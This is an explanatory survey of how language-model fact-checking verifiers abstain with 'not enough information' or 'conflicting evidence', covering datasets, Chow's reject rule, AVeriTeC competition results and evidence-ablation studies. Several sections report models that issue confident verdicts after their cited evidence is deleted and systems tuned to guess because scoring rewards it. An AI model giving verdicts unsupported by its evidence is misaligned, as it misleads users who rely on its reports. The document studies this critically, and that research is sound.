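# Abstention by language model fact-checkers when evidence is insufficient or conflicting

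## What can a language model verifier answer besides true and false?

Automated fact-checking uses software to test claims against written evidence. In many current systems, the last step is for a large language model, called a verifier (or, in some papers, a judge), to read the evidence and decide what it establishes. The verifier's answer is called a verdict. It can be that the evidence supports the claim or that the evidence refutes it, but often the evidence does neither. A search may find nothing on the point, or it may find good sources that contradict each other. Many systems therefore also let the verifier answer "not enough information" (NEI) or "conflicting evidence". A verifier that gives either of these answers abstains, meaning that it takes no side.

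### From claim to verdict

A system checking the invented claim "Millbrook library cut its opening hours in 2024" first turns it into one or more search queries and runs them over a store of documents, such as Wikipedia, a collection of scientific abstracts or an archive of web pages. The search returns a ranked list of passages, usually more than the verifier will read, so a selection step keeps a few of them as the evidence packet. The verifier reads the claim and the packet and returns a verdict.

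Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, built a pipeline of this kind and saved the packet behind every verdict. The packet holds at most eight passages and 16,000 characters. The system selects it afresh whenever a search brings in new passages, so a later search can displace a useful passage found earlier. The verifier chooses one of the four verdicts, marks each passage as for or against the claim with a confidence for each mark, and estimates how much of the claim the evidence covers. A separate program then compares the marks with the verdict. It accepts "supported", for example, only if the model marked at least one passage as supporting with a confidence of 0.6 or more and reported that the evidence covers what the claim asserts. If the model marked passages on both sides, the program accepts only "conflicting". Any verdict that fails a rule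 becomes NEI.

The NEI a user sees is therefore not always the verifier's own answer. One claim in their test set is that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search found the sentence that describes the holiday as honouring those contributions. The model reasoned that the sentence refuted the claim and marked it as refuting, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage was marked as supporting, the program changed the verdict to NEI, although the packet contained enough evidence to refute the claim.

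### One claim, three packets

A verdict describes how a claim stands to a packet. Here is the library claim with three of them, each containing the one before.

| Packet | Passages | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | A 2024 news item on the library's new roof; a council page with its address | NEI |
| One-sided | The same two, plus the library's annual report, which gives its hours as 48 a week throughout 2023 and 2024 | Refuted |
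| Two-sided | The same three, plus a newspaper article of June 2024 reporting 36 hours a week since March, down from 48 | Conflicting |

The library is the same in every row. A verifier that answers NEI on the silent packet and "refuted" on the one-sided packet is consistent, and both answers are correct.

NEI can also be the right answer when the claim is true and the verifier has most of the proof. Pavlíček and colleagues illustrate their searches with the made-up claim that the founder of Acme was born in France. Proving it takes three passages: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France. The passage about Alder shares no significant word with the claim except "France", so a search using the claim's wording can easily miss it. A verifier that has only the two passages about Mira should answer NEI, because neither shows that Alder is in France.

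### Where the labels come from

Researchers commonly test verifiers on four public datasets, and the verdicts have slightly different meanings across them. Each dataset has reference labels, which are the verdicts its annotators assigned, and researchers score models against these labels.

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) uses three labels, supported, refuted and not enough information (NEI), for 185,445 claims about the contents of Wikipedia. Annotators turned sentences from the opening sections of popular pages into short claims and altered many of these, for instance by negating them or swapping one entity for another. Other annotators, who did not know which sentence a claim came from, then searched Wikipedia for evidence and labelled the claim. They chose NEI when no amount of information in Wikipedia could support or refute it. The team avoided "true" and "false" because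 Wikipedia is not the only source worth consulting.

FEVER's NEI label therefore describes all of Wikipedia, while a verifier receives only a handful of sentences. If the search fails on a claim that Wikipedia supports, the reference label is still "supported", and a verifier that correctly answers NEI for the sentences it received is marked wrong. NEI claims also come with no evidence, so experimenters have to choose which sentences to pair with them. Thorne and colleagues tried random sentences from Wikipedia and sentences from the page closest to the claim. Training on random sentences gave better results when the evidence was ideal, but worse results in the full pipeline, where the classifier labeled passages that were on topic but uninformative as support or refutation. Accuracy with correct evidence in the full pipeline was 23.5%, against 32.6% for training on the closest page.

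FEVER has no label for sources that disagree, but its analysis of 961 system errors includes five claims for which the system had found evidence that contradicted the reference evidence. Some of these conflicts came from mistaken identity and others from inconsistencies in Wikipedia. For example, one page listed Pakistan's economy as the 41st largest and another listed it as the 42nd.

Conflicting evidence is harder to avoid in science. Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fact or Fiction*, built SciFact from 1,409 claims and 5,183 research abstracts that serve as evidence. Experts and students wrote the claims from sentences in which one paper cites another, and an expert wrote negated versions of some claims to obtain refuted ones. The labels are again support, refutation and no information, but each applies to one claim paired with one abstract, because the team thought an overall verdict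 would need a systematic review by a group of experts. Under this scheme one abstract can support a claim that another refutes. This never happens within SciFact, but it did when the team ran their system on claims about COVID-19. For the claim that patients respond well to the drug combination lopinavir/ritonavir, the system retrieved one abstract that described falling viral loads and another in which the treatment had failed. *SciFact-Open* (2022), which extends the search to 500,000 abstracts, raised a different problem, evidence that supports only a special case of the claim.

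*Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) introduces VitaminC, a dataset designed so that the verdict on a claim depends on the evidence supplied with it. Schuster and colleagues collected Wikipedia edits that changed a fact and had annotators write claims that the old sentence supports and the new one refutes, or vice versa. One claim puts sales of the Toyota Prius above 5 million cars and below 65.5% of the company's total. The older sentence refutes it, giving 4.7 million and 66.8%, and the newer one supports it, giving 5.264 million and 65.4%. Where an edit created no outright contradiction, annotators used the label "not enough information" (NEI). The dataset also includes invented evidence. One invented sentence refutes the true claim that a president honoured Tom Hanks, and a verifier has to follow that sentence rather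 than what it learned in training. A classifier trained on FEVER alone changed its verdict on only 56% of the pairs of contrasting evidence, compared with 86% after VitaminC was added to its training. Schuster and colleagues also used NEI to define the important words in a piece of evidence as the smallest set whose removal changes the label to NEI. In the Prius sentence, those would be the figures.

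The fourth verdict comes from *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), a dataset of 4,568 real claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had already investigated. For each claim, annotators wrote questions and answered them from web pages, using pages older than the claim where possible. Another annotator, who saw the questions and answers but not the fact-checkers' article, then had to reach the same verdict independently. If the two still disagreed after a second round, the team dropped the claim. Each label therefore depends on the evidence in the dataset, even if the fact-checkers concluded otherwise. Systems that compete on AVeriTeC often search a fixed store of web articles instead of the live web, and *ClaimCheck* (2025) gives the store's size as roughly 1,000 articles per claim.

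AVeriTeC adds the label "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", which covers two different situations. In one, sources disagree, as in the two-sided packet about the library. In the other, the sources don't conflict, but a technically true claim misleads by leaving something out. The annotation guidelines give the example of "Alice has never lost an election", where the evidence shows that Alice has only run unopposed. A model that answers "supported" about Alice has missed context, which is a different mistake from choosing one of two incompatible reports. An error rate measured on this label mixes the two mistakes. The label is also rare, at 6.3% of test claims. Another 6.2% carry NEI and 62.0% are refuted, because journalists mostly pick false or misleading claims to check.

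FEVER and AVeriTeC also differ on when missing evidence can refute a claim. Both sets of guidelines discuss the claim "Shakira is Canadian". In FEVER, a sentence describing her as a Colombian singer is not enough to refute it, because people can hold two citizenships and annotators were told not to use their own knowledge of the world, so the label is NEI. The AVeriTeC guidelines allow "refuted", because so much is on record about Shakira that a connection to Canada would have shown up. They choose NEI, however, for the claim that Kenya's COVID-19 curfew was its first nationwide curfew since independence. Annotators found no earlier one, but records of an old curfew might not be online. AVeriTeC thus treats missing evidence as refutation when the fact, if true, would surely appear in the record. This rule is sensible for real claims, but it means that a verifier that follows FEVER's rule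 will look too cautious on some AVeriTeC claims even if it has read the evidence correctly.

### Missing evidence, conflicting evidence and an unsure model

Keeping "refuted" separate from "not enough information" (NEI) matters in practice. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had language models write encyclopedia articles from memory, then used a second model to label each claim supported, refuted or insufficient. On subjects that Wikipedia covers, the checker found 68.4% of GPT-5 mini's claims supported and 1.2% refuted, and could not settle the other 30.5% from Wikipedia. A checker with only "supported" and "not supported" would have put close to a third of the claims in the second group, which a reader could easily have mistaken for the share of false claims.

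NEI and "conflicting" also need separating because they call for different repairs, as Xu (2026) explains in *Cherry-pick Override*. When evidence is missing, a better search or a larger store may supply a passage that makes "supported" or "refuted" the right answer, as in the step from the silent to the one-sided library packet. When the packet already contains both sides, a verifier that picks one has not erred for lack of a passage, and Xu concludes that no amount of further retrieval will help. This is right about the verifier's error, but a further search can sometimes resolve the conflict itself. If the newspaper had printed a correction of its story about the library, a packet that included the correction would refute the claim. Xu accepts that a source's quality, date or scope can justify choosing a side, but more articles repeating either figure would not supply such a reason. A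 further search can also reveal a conflict, since a packet is sometimes one-sided only because the earlier search missed the opposing source.

The verdicts NEI and "conflicting" describe the evidence in the packet, which is separate from how confident the model is. If the packet doesn't give the library's opening hours, a model that learned them in training might be very sure whether the claim is true, but NEI would still be the right verdict on that evidence. A model can also be unsure about a packet that settles the claim. Wadden and colleagues show an abstract that supports a claim about heart injury, but only for a reader who knows that raised troponin, a heart muscle protein, is a sign of such injury. A model without that knowledge could reasonably have low confidence, but it would be wrong to answer that the evidence is insufficient.

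A verifier can also be highly confident when the evidence conflicts. Xu gave a panel of three language models the AVeriTeC claim "face masks cause hypoxia" (a shortage of oxygen in the body). The evidence packet contained a general refutation for healthy people and a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. The reference label is "conflicting", but the panel returned "refuted" with a mean confidence of 0.96. Some readers would defend that answer over the label, since the refutation holds for most people. But the confidence score did not reflect the qualification, so a rule that abstains only when confidence is low would have accepted the verdict.

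A verifier with four verdicts can make two opposite errors about abstention. Overcommitment is a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" on a claim whose reference label is NEI or conflicting, such as answering "refuted" on the silent library packet or the two-sided one. Excess abstention is a verdict of NEI or conflicting on a claim that the evidence settles, such as answering NEI on the one-sided packet, where the annual report gives the hours. Xu counts overcommitment only where the system offered the verifier a way to abstain, which seems fair, because a model limited to "supported" and "refuted" has to choose one. Answering NEI when the evidence conflicts belongs to neither category. The verifier is right to abstain but gives the wrong reason, and a system that acts on that reason will search for evidence it already has. Datasets with three labels cannot capture this mistake, and Pavlíček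 and colleagues count "conflicting" as NEI when they score FEVER claims. A verifier that answered NEI to everything would never overcommit, so a low rate of overcommitment means little without the rate of excess abstention.

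## When should a verifier decline, and what does ordinary scoring reward?

How readily a verifier should abstain depends on how much worse a wrong verdict is than no verdict. C. K. Chow analyzed this tradeoff for machines that read printed characters in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (1957) and developed the analysis further in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Suppose the penalty is 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong answer, and d for declining, where d is between 0 and 1. If the machine's best answer has probability p of being right, the penalty for answering is 1 − p on average. The machine should therefore answer when p is at least 1 − d and decline otherwise.

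If a wrong verdict carries a penalty of 1 and declining carries a penalty of d = 0.3, the threshold for answering is 0.7. A verifier that gives "refuted" a probability of 0.65 has an expected penalty of 0.35 for answering and 0.3 for declining, so it should decline. At 0.80, the expected penalty for answering falls to 0.20, so it should answer. A newsroom that publishes verdicts under its own name might set d at 0.05 and require 95% certainty, while a tool that only sorts claims for a human checker could use d = 0.4. If every claim is either supported or refuted, the more likely verdict always has a probability of at least 0.5, so a verifier should never decline when d is above 0.5.

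The rule assumes that p is accurate, meaning that answers with a probability of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. A verifier's stated confidence may not be accurate in this sense, as the panel's very confident verdict on the face-mask claim suggests.

### Coverage and selective error

A threshold applied to a set of claims determines coverage, the share of claims that receive a true-or-false verdict, and selective error, the share of those verdicts that are wrong. In a hypothetical set of 100 claims, each either true or false, a verifier has a 0.95 probability of being right on each of 50 claims, 0.80 on each of 30 and 0.55 on each of the remaining 20. The table shows the average results of three policies on these claims.

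| Policy | Coverage | Wrong verdicts | Selective error | Total cost at d = 0.3 | Plain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 100% | 17.5 | 17.5% | 17.5 | 82.5% |
| Answer at 0.7 or above | 80% | 8.5 | 10.6% | 14.5 | 71.5% |
| Answer at 0.9 or above | 50% | 2.5 | 5.0% | 17.5 | 47.5% |

Neither selective error nor coverage means much alone, since a verifier can reach a very low selective error by answering only the few claims it finds easiest. The risk-coverage curve plots selective error against coverage for every possible threshold. If the verifier's probabilities separate easy claims from hard ones, the error falls as coverage shrinks. If they carry no information, the curve is flat, and declining reduces the number of answers without making them more accurate. Chow (1970) derived the slope of a closely related curve, which plots errors against rejections. A claim at the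 threshold has a probability d of being answered wrongly, so withholding one more such claim removes d errors on average.

Plain accuracy, in the last column, counts a declined claim as a miss. This is equivalent to setting d = 1, which puts Chow's threshold at zero, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right does no worse than declining. In the example, the policy that scores best at d = 0.3 is 11 points less accurate than the policy that always answers, because it declines 20 claims and near-coin-flip guesses would have got 11 of them right.

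### When NEI is one of the scored labels

In fact-checking datasets, by contrast, NEI and "conflicting" are labels that a verifier can get right. Abstaining earns full credit when it matches the reference label and nothing when it doesn't, so a verifier maximises accuracy by giving the most probable label. If it assigns probabilities of 0.45 to "refuted", 0.35 to NEI and 0.20 to "supported", it should answer "refuted", even though by its own estimate that answer is more likely to be wrong than right.

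A rare label is seldom the best guess. In the original AVeriTeC test set, refuted claims outnumber NEI claims ten to one. By Bayes' rule, a cue must be more than ten times as common among NEI claims as among refuted ones before NEI becomes the better guess. A cue that is only five times as common, which is good by most standards, still leaves "refuted" twice as likely.

Label shares affect which verdict scores best even when a verifier relies only on its evidence packet, because on AVeriTeC, as on FEVER, a failed search leaves the reference label unchanged. Suppose a search misses the evidence for 30% of supported and refuted claims, and every NEI claim yields a packet with no evidence either way. Out of 1,000 claims with AVeriTeC's label shares, such packets would include 186 refuted claims, about 77 supported claims and 62 NEI claims. The right verdict on each of these packets is NEI, yet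 answering "refuted" every time would match the reference label three times as often. The two answers would match equally often if the search missed the evidence for 10% of the refuted claims. A miss rate well above that is plausible for real systems, because for 297 of the 500 development claims, at least one of the annotators' source documents had no usable text in the store.

The organisers of the AVeriTeC competitions tried to discourage unsupported verdicts by scoring systems on the share of claims for which they gave both a correct verdict and adequate evidence. In principle, a lucky guess of "refuted" then earns nothing when the available evidence doesn't address the claim. But the first competition judged evidence by its word overlap with the annotators' questions and answers. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues,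 2024) reports almost no correlation (0.005) between this measure and human ratings of how much of the reference evidence a system had recovered. One submission passed with evidence that was worded like the reference evidence but contradicted its figures. The first competition therefore did less to discourage unsupported verdicts than its design intended.

### What the AVeriTeC teams did

Team Papelo, a one-person entry, decided that it was always best to guess a label other than NEI or "conflicting", which covered 7.0% and 7.6% of the development set. Its system asks a question about the claim, searches the web, and asks follow-up questions until GPT-4o considers the claim settled or the questions run out. GPT-4o then reads all the answers and gives the verdict. *Multi-hop Evidence Pursuit Meets the Web* (Malon, 2024) compares a final prompt offering all four labels with one offering only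 "supported" and "refuted".

The table compares the two prompts on the first 200 development claims. It also includes three open models that Singhal, Patwa and colleagues (2024) ran on all 500 development claims, with four labels available, in *Evidence-backed Fact Checking using RAG and Few-Shot In-Context Learning with LLMs*. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines, for each label, the share of the verifier's uses of that label that were right and the share of claims with that reference label that it labeled correctly.

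| System | Accuracy | F1 supported | F1 refuted | F1 NEI | F1 conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malon, four labels | 0.415 | 0.486 | 0.593 | 0.148 | 0.069 |
| Malon, two labels | 0.750 | 0.716 | 0.841 | 0 | 0 |
| Singhal, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.662 | 0.613 | 0.809 | 0.022 | 0 |
| Singhal, Mixtral 8x22B | 0.636 | 0.605 | 0.780 | 0.126 | 0.117 |
| Singhal, Qwen2 72B | 0.610 | 0.620 | 0.754 | 0.157 | 0.153 |

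Removing the labels for insufficient and conflicting evidence raised the accuracy of Malon's system from 83 to 150 correct out of 200 claims. With all four labels, its accuracy was 41.5%, lower than the 61.0% that a program always answering "refuted" would score on the full development set. The three models tested by Singhal and colleagues show the same pattern with all the labels available. Llama has the highest accuracy but almost never gets a rare label right, while Qwen2 does best on both rare labels and has the lowest accuracy.

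Malon's system can only answer "supported" or "refuted", so it gets every claim labelled NEI or conflicting wrong. Those claims make up 14.6% of the full development set, and the system confuses "supported" with "refuted" on another 10.0%. Its accuracy of 75.4% therefore hides the fact that more than half of its errors are overcommitments resulting from Malon's choice to use two labels. Malon does warn readers not to trust the verdicts without reading the system's reasons.

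GPT-4o doesn't always score low with four labels. Ullrich, Mlynář and Drchal (2024), in *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC*, used the same version of the model with all four labels and reached 72% on the development set. Their prompt included the ten most similar training claims with their verdicts, and the model rated its agreement with each label from 1 to 5 before choosing one. The examples would have given some indication of how rarely annotators used certain labels, but they may not explain the whole gap, because the searches also differed.

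Ullrich and colleagues also show that the choice of metric can change which model ranks first. By accuracy, Llama 3.1 70B is first at 0.73, followed by GPT-4o at 0.72 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0.64. By macro F1, the plain average of the four F1 scores, the order reverses, with Claude at 0.49, GPT-4o at 0.46 and Llama at 0.44. Pavlíček and colleagues similarly report that one system has 65.0% accuracy on AVeriTeC but 57.6% balanced accuracy, which gives each label equal weight.

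The Czech team's prototypes all had an F1 near zero on the conflicting class. The team trained a separate classifier just to recognise conflicting or cherry-picked evidence, but it failed to learn the task, which they attributed to the label making up less than 7% of the training claims. Some of the reference labels were also doubtful. When the team checked 20 development claims, they found cases where the document store contained a professional fact-check of the same claim. Their system used it to reach the correct verdict, but the annotators had assigned another label, often NEI.

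Nearly every entry in the competition scored poorly on the rare labels. The table gives AVeriTeC scores by reference label for a few entries. The 2025 figures come from *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025).

| Entry | All claims | Supported | Refuted | NEI | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, TUDA_MAI (1st) | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
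| 2024, Dunamu-ml (4th) | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 2024, Papelo (5th) | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025, CTU AIC (1st) | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 2025, average of seven teams | not given | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Papelo came fifth of 21 despite scoring zero on the two rare labels. Schlichtkrull and colleagues note that ignoring these labels was a common strategy, but that many top systems, including the winner, still made significant gains on them. Those gains had little effect on the ranking. The two labels make up roughly 14% of the 2,215 test claims, so the winner's scores of 0.12 and 0.19 on them contributed about two of its 63 points, and it led the runner-up by six.

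The 2025 competition limited teams to open models on a single GPU and about a minute per claim. No system scored above 0.1 on either rare label, as Pavlíček and colleagues note and the organisers' report confirms. These are AVeriTeC scores, which count a verdict only if another language model judges that the system recovered at least half of the facts in the reference evidence. That requirement lowers scores on every label, and even refuted claims average only 0.28. The best score on conflicting claims, 0.06, amounts to one claim out of 17, because only 1.7% of the 1,000 test claims have that label. Still, the evidence requirement alone probably doesn't explain a drop as large as that from 0.28 on refuted claims to 0.03 on NEI claims. Akhtar and colleagues point out that some teams left out the rare labels altogether, and that favouring "refuted" is an advantage when that label dominates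 the data.

The 2026 edition moved to claims that combine text with an image, and the imbalance grew. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95.3% of the 793 training claims are refuted and 0.8%, or about six claims, are conflicting. Only one of the 152 development claims is conflicting, so a team tuning its system on that set could learn almost nothing about when to answer "conflicting", and would lose at most one correct verdict by never giving that answer. The test set is less lopsided, with 78.1% refuted, 6.0% NEI and 2.0% conflicting.

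### Does scoring teach models to guess?

Malon removed the labels by hand, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that scoring also discourages abstention while language models are being developed, before anyone builds a verifier from them. A model trained to predict text will make some false statements, particularly about arbitrary facts that it has seen rarely or never. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance in such cases, but most of the prominent benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that always guesses therefore outranks an otherwise identical model that admits ignorance, and developers who optimise for these benchmarks end up with models that guess.

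Kalai and colleagues propose putting Chow's rule into the test instructions. Each question would state a confidence threshold t, with one point for a right answer, none for declining, and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong one. Answering then has a positive expected score only when p, the probability of being right, is greater than t. For t = 0.7 the penalty is about 2.3 points, which matches d = 0.3 in Chow's rule. They want this change made to the main benchmarks, because a separate test of honesty would do little while every other leaderboard still rewarded guessing.

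The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but whether models guess because of it is an empirical question. The best broad evidence on how they behave comes from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which brings together 20 datasets containing over 35,000 unanswerable questions, such as questions with a false premise, questions nobody knows the answer to, and maths problems with necessary facts deleted. A small language model judged whether each response abstained, agreeing with human annotators 88% of the time. The main measure is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which a model abstained. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of known unknowns to nearly zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. Llama models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters barely differed.

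Two results from Kirichenko and colleagues fit the guessing argument. Models tuned for step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less, on average, than the models they were built from, and often gave a definite answer even when their reasoning included doubts. The researchers tracked Tülu 3, a family of open models, through successive stages of training. The stage that lowered abstention was the one that rewards verifiably correct answers, as Kalai and colleagues would expect.

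Other results fit less well. Training after the initial text-prediction phase raised abstention overall in the Tülu models, so later training as a whole doesn't simply teach guessing. The exception was questions whose context lacks a necessary detail, which most closely resemble claims that the evidence doesn't address. Both reasoning models in the 24% comparison learned by imitating other reasoning models' solutions rather than directly from rewards, so they may have picked up a style in which every solution ends with an answer. Changing the system prompt also increased abstention, which suggests that the habit of answering depends partly on how the model interprets the task. All of the models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the comparison would need repeating on current ones.

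The guessing argument predicts that verifiers trained to answer regardless will pick a side even when the packet has no relevant evidence, and that reasoning models will do so more than their predecessors. The AVeriTeC record gives this mixed support. Malon found that GPT-4o chose NEI too often when the prompt offered it, and the organisers repeat his point that language models tend to overuse both rare labels. In 2026, Pavlíček and colleagues also saw judges from eight model families abstain. Models may choose NEI more readily because it is one of the listed answers, whereas "I don't know" in reply to an open question looks like a failure to answer. Some of the apparent overuse will also be correct, because a failed search left the packet empty.

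The finished competition systems instead tended to give a verdict even when the evidence was insufficient. In both years, evaluators drawn largely from the competing teams gave their own verdicts based on the evidence the systems had retrieved. Where they judged that evidence insufficient, the system had answered "supported" or "refuted" in 72% of cases in 2024 (49 of 68) and 70% in 2025. The evaluators were judging the retrieved evidence itself, so failed searches can't explain the disagreement. But some builders had removed the NEI label or tuned their systems to avoid it in order to score better, and the published figures don't separate the effect of those choices from what the underlying models would have done.

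Neither AbstentionBench nor the competitions test the guessing argument directly on verifiers. A direct test would require training the same verifier twice on the same claims, once rewarding plain accuracy and once penalizing wrong verdicts, then comparing coverage and selective error on evidence packets that humans had labelled as silent, one-sided or two-sided.

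## What do models do when the evidence does not settle the claim?

One way to test whether a verdict depends on the evidence packet is to remove the passages that settle the claim and run the verifier again. For example, removing the annual report from the one-sided library packet changes the correct verdict from "refuted" to NEI. A verifier that still returns "refuted" must be relying on something other than the report.

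### Removing the evidence round by round

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran this test over four rounds in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*. The verifier receives a claim and a set of numbered sentences, and returns a verdict with the numbers of the sentences it relies on. The researchers delete those sentences, ask about the same claim again using the rest, then delete whatever the verifier cites next, and so on. Because they delete the sentences the verifier itself chose, they can see whether its verdict depends on the evidence it cites.

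The claims come from FEVER, SciFact, Climate-FEVER (claims about climate, checked against Wikipedia) and Check-COVID (claims about COVID-19, checked against scientific and medical sources), and all have the reference label "supported" or "refuted". An ideal verifier would get the verdict right at the start, cite every sentence that establishes it, and answer NEI from the first deletion. Its accuracy against the original labels would then drop to zero, so low accuracy after a deletion is good in this test.

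The researchers measure the immediate response as 1 − a₁/a₀ and the final response as 1 − a₄/a₀, where a₀ is the accuracy on the full evidence and a₁ to a₄ are the accuracies after each deletion. An ideal verifier scores 100% on both. The table converts the scores of four models, none specially trained for the task, into the number of claims per 100 whose verdict still matched the original label.

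| Model | FEVER, full evidence | FEVER, after 1 deletion | FEVER, after 4 | SciFact, full evidence | SciFact, after 1 deletion | SciFact, after 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 | 47 | 27 | 83 | 43 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 87 | 39 | 19 | 83 | 31 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 83 | 27 | 4 | 76 | 20 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81 | 20 | 1 | 77 | 18 | 2 |

All four models kept many of their verdicts after the researchers deleted the sentences the models had cited as evidence. On FEVER, the share of initially correct verdicts that survived the first deletion ranged from 25% for Gemini to 56% for Llama. When the researchers deleted the sentence supporting the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London, a Llama model kept its verdict of "supported" and cited another sentence that doesn't establish the claim. In other cases the models cited nothing or gave the number of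 a sentence that didn't exist.

Deng and colleagues conclude that current models rely more on what they learned in training than on the evidence. Their results support this much better for some models than for others. By the fourth deletion, Gemini and Qwen kept at most 5% of their correct verdicts on every dataset. Llama kept 32% on FEVER and 27% on Climate-FEVER, and GPT-4o mini kept 22% on FEVER but less than 4% on the other datasets. These models are small or older, so the results may not carry over to the strongest current ones.

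When models abandoned a correct verdict after evidence was deleted, they mostly switched to "not enough information" (NEI). Direct switches between "supported" and "refuted" never exceeded 3% for any model and dataset. But the measure follows only verdicts that match the reference label, so it misses cases where a model wrongly answers "supported" at the start and repeats it after every deletion. Such a verdict is at least as harmful as a correct one given without evidence.

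### Why does a verdict outlast its evidence?

Some of the surviving verdicts may be correct given the remaining evidence. Suppose the library packet also held a council notice giving the same opening hours as the annual report. A verifier that cited only the report would lose it in the first round, but "refuted" would still be correct because of the notice. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that such redundancy makes it hard to tell whether a model is reading the evidence or recalling the answer.

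In 8% of its correct FEVER verdicts, Llama cited none of the sentences that annotators had marked as evidence, so the first deletion left all of those sentences in place. When a model cites a sentence number that doesn't exist, the next round deletes nothing. But leftover evidence probably doesn't explain the differences between models. All four initially cited between 65% and 70% of the annotated evidence on FEVER, yet the share of verdicts Llama kept after the first deletion was more than twice Gemini's.

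Deng and colleagues favour model memory as the explanation and looked for signs of it inside the network. They gave a model claims with evidence and told it to use only that evidence. They also gave it claims without evidence and told it to use general knowledge. For each condition, they kept the most active neurons, the network's individual computing units, until these accounted for 90% of the total signal. The two sets overlapped by 73.3%, but each contained neurons the other lacked. The researchers interpret the neurons specific to the no-evidence condition as a trace of memory that may compete with the supplied evidence.

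This is weak evidence for competition because the two conditions differ in their instructions and in whether a document is present, and either difference could activate different neurons. A useful control would compare two evidence packets on different topics to show how much the sets of active neurons vary when the task stays the same. Even if the extra neurons carry remembered facts, their activity without a packet doesn't show that they override the evidence when a packet is present.

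A second analysis followed the model's internal state just before it began its answer. As the researchers deleted evidence, this state moved towards the one the model had when it answered from general knowledge. On SciFact, the measure of alignment between the two directions rose from 0.427 to 0.456. A version of the model trained to answer NEI on stripped packets stayed near 0.430. But any model that reads its input would be expected to move somewhat in this direction, because a packet becomes more like no packet as evidence is deleted. The trained version moved less, but its state probably also reflects the different answer it was about to give.

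The differences between datasets fit the memory explanation better. Llama kept 32% of its correct verdicts on FEVER, where many claims concern popular Wikipedia pages, and about 7% on both SciFact and Check-COVID, where an 8-billion-parameter model is less likely to have memorized the answers. Document length could also matter, because four deletions may leave very little of a scientific abstract but much more of a long Wikipedia page.

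The best reason to doubt that memory is the full explanation comes from a comparison the researchers made for another purpose. They trained Llama further on FEVER claims, each with its full evidence and labelled supported or refuted. Its accuracy rose from 83% to 96%, and after four deletions it was still right on about 86% of claims, compared with 27% before the extra training. The extra training may have taught the model some facts about the same Wikipedia pages, but it also kept between 82% and 92% of its correct verdicts on the three datasets it had not trained on. The simplest explanation is that NEI was never a correct answer in this training, so the model learned to take a side every time.

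A model that always takes a side will often be right by chance, since it has only two labels to choose from. The wording of a claim can improve its guesses. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, cite a 2019 finding that classifiers can partly solve the fact-checking dataset FEVER from the claims alone. A model that still gives a verdict after its evidence is removed must therefore be willing to answer without support and have some basis for choosing a side, and memory is only one of several possible bases.

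Researchers could separate them by asking for a verdict on each claim without a packet and checking whether the verdicts that stay the same after deletion are the ones the model gives from memory. They could also supply evidence that contradicts what the model learned, as the invented sentences in VitaminC do. Deng and colleagues prompted their models without evidence, but used the results to compare internal states and did not report whether the verdicts matched.

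### Passages written for other claims

A different design replaces the whole packet instead of removing parts of it. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, drew 300 claims from AVeriTeC's training data, of which 105 were supported, 105 refuted, 45 NEI and 45 conflicting. For each claim, they built one packet from the annotators' questions and answers and another of the same size from questions and answers written for other claims. A program chose the substitute passages based on the words they shared with the claim. It took at most one passage from each group of related claims and skipped those whose original claim looked like a paraphrase of the one being checked. Most packets held eight passages, and none indicated where a passage came from.

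The researchers gave the substitute packets to two single judges, the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3.5, and instructed them to use only the supplied data and not to fill gaps from memory. They also gave the packets to two versions of a procedure called a Tribunal. Two model roles each propose quotations that support or refute the claim, and a program checks that the quotations occur in the packet. Another model role, the auditor, then reads each quotation without knowing which side it was meant to help. The program issues a verdict only if the auditor's reading agrees with the proposal. Otherwise, the Tribunal abstains.

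| Procedure | Verdicts on 300 substitute packets | Share of claims | Verdicts matching the reference label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B judge | 43 | 14% | 27 |
| 27B judge | 21 | 7% | 17 |
| Tribunal, 9B in every role | 38 | 13% | 28 |
| Tribunal, 9B with a 27B auditor | 25 | 8% | 19 |

Every procedure was expected to abstain on all 300 claims, and each sometimes failed to do so. As Pavlíček and colleagues point out, the 7% to 14% figures should not be read as error rates, because no one checked whether each substitute packet was uninformative. A passage written for another claim on a related topic can happen to settle the claim being tested, and a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" is then correct.

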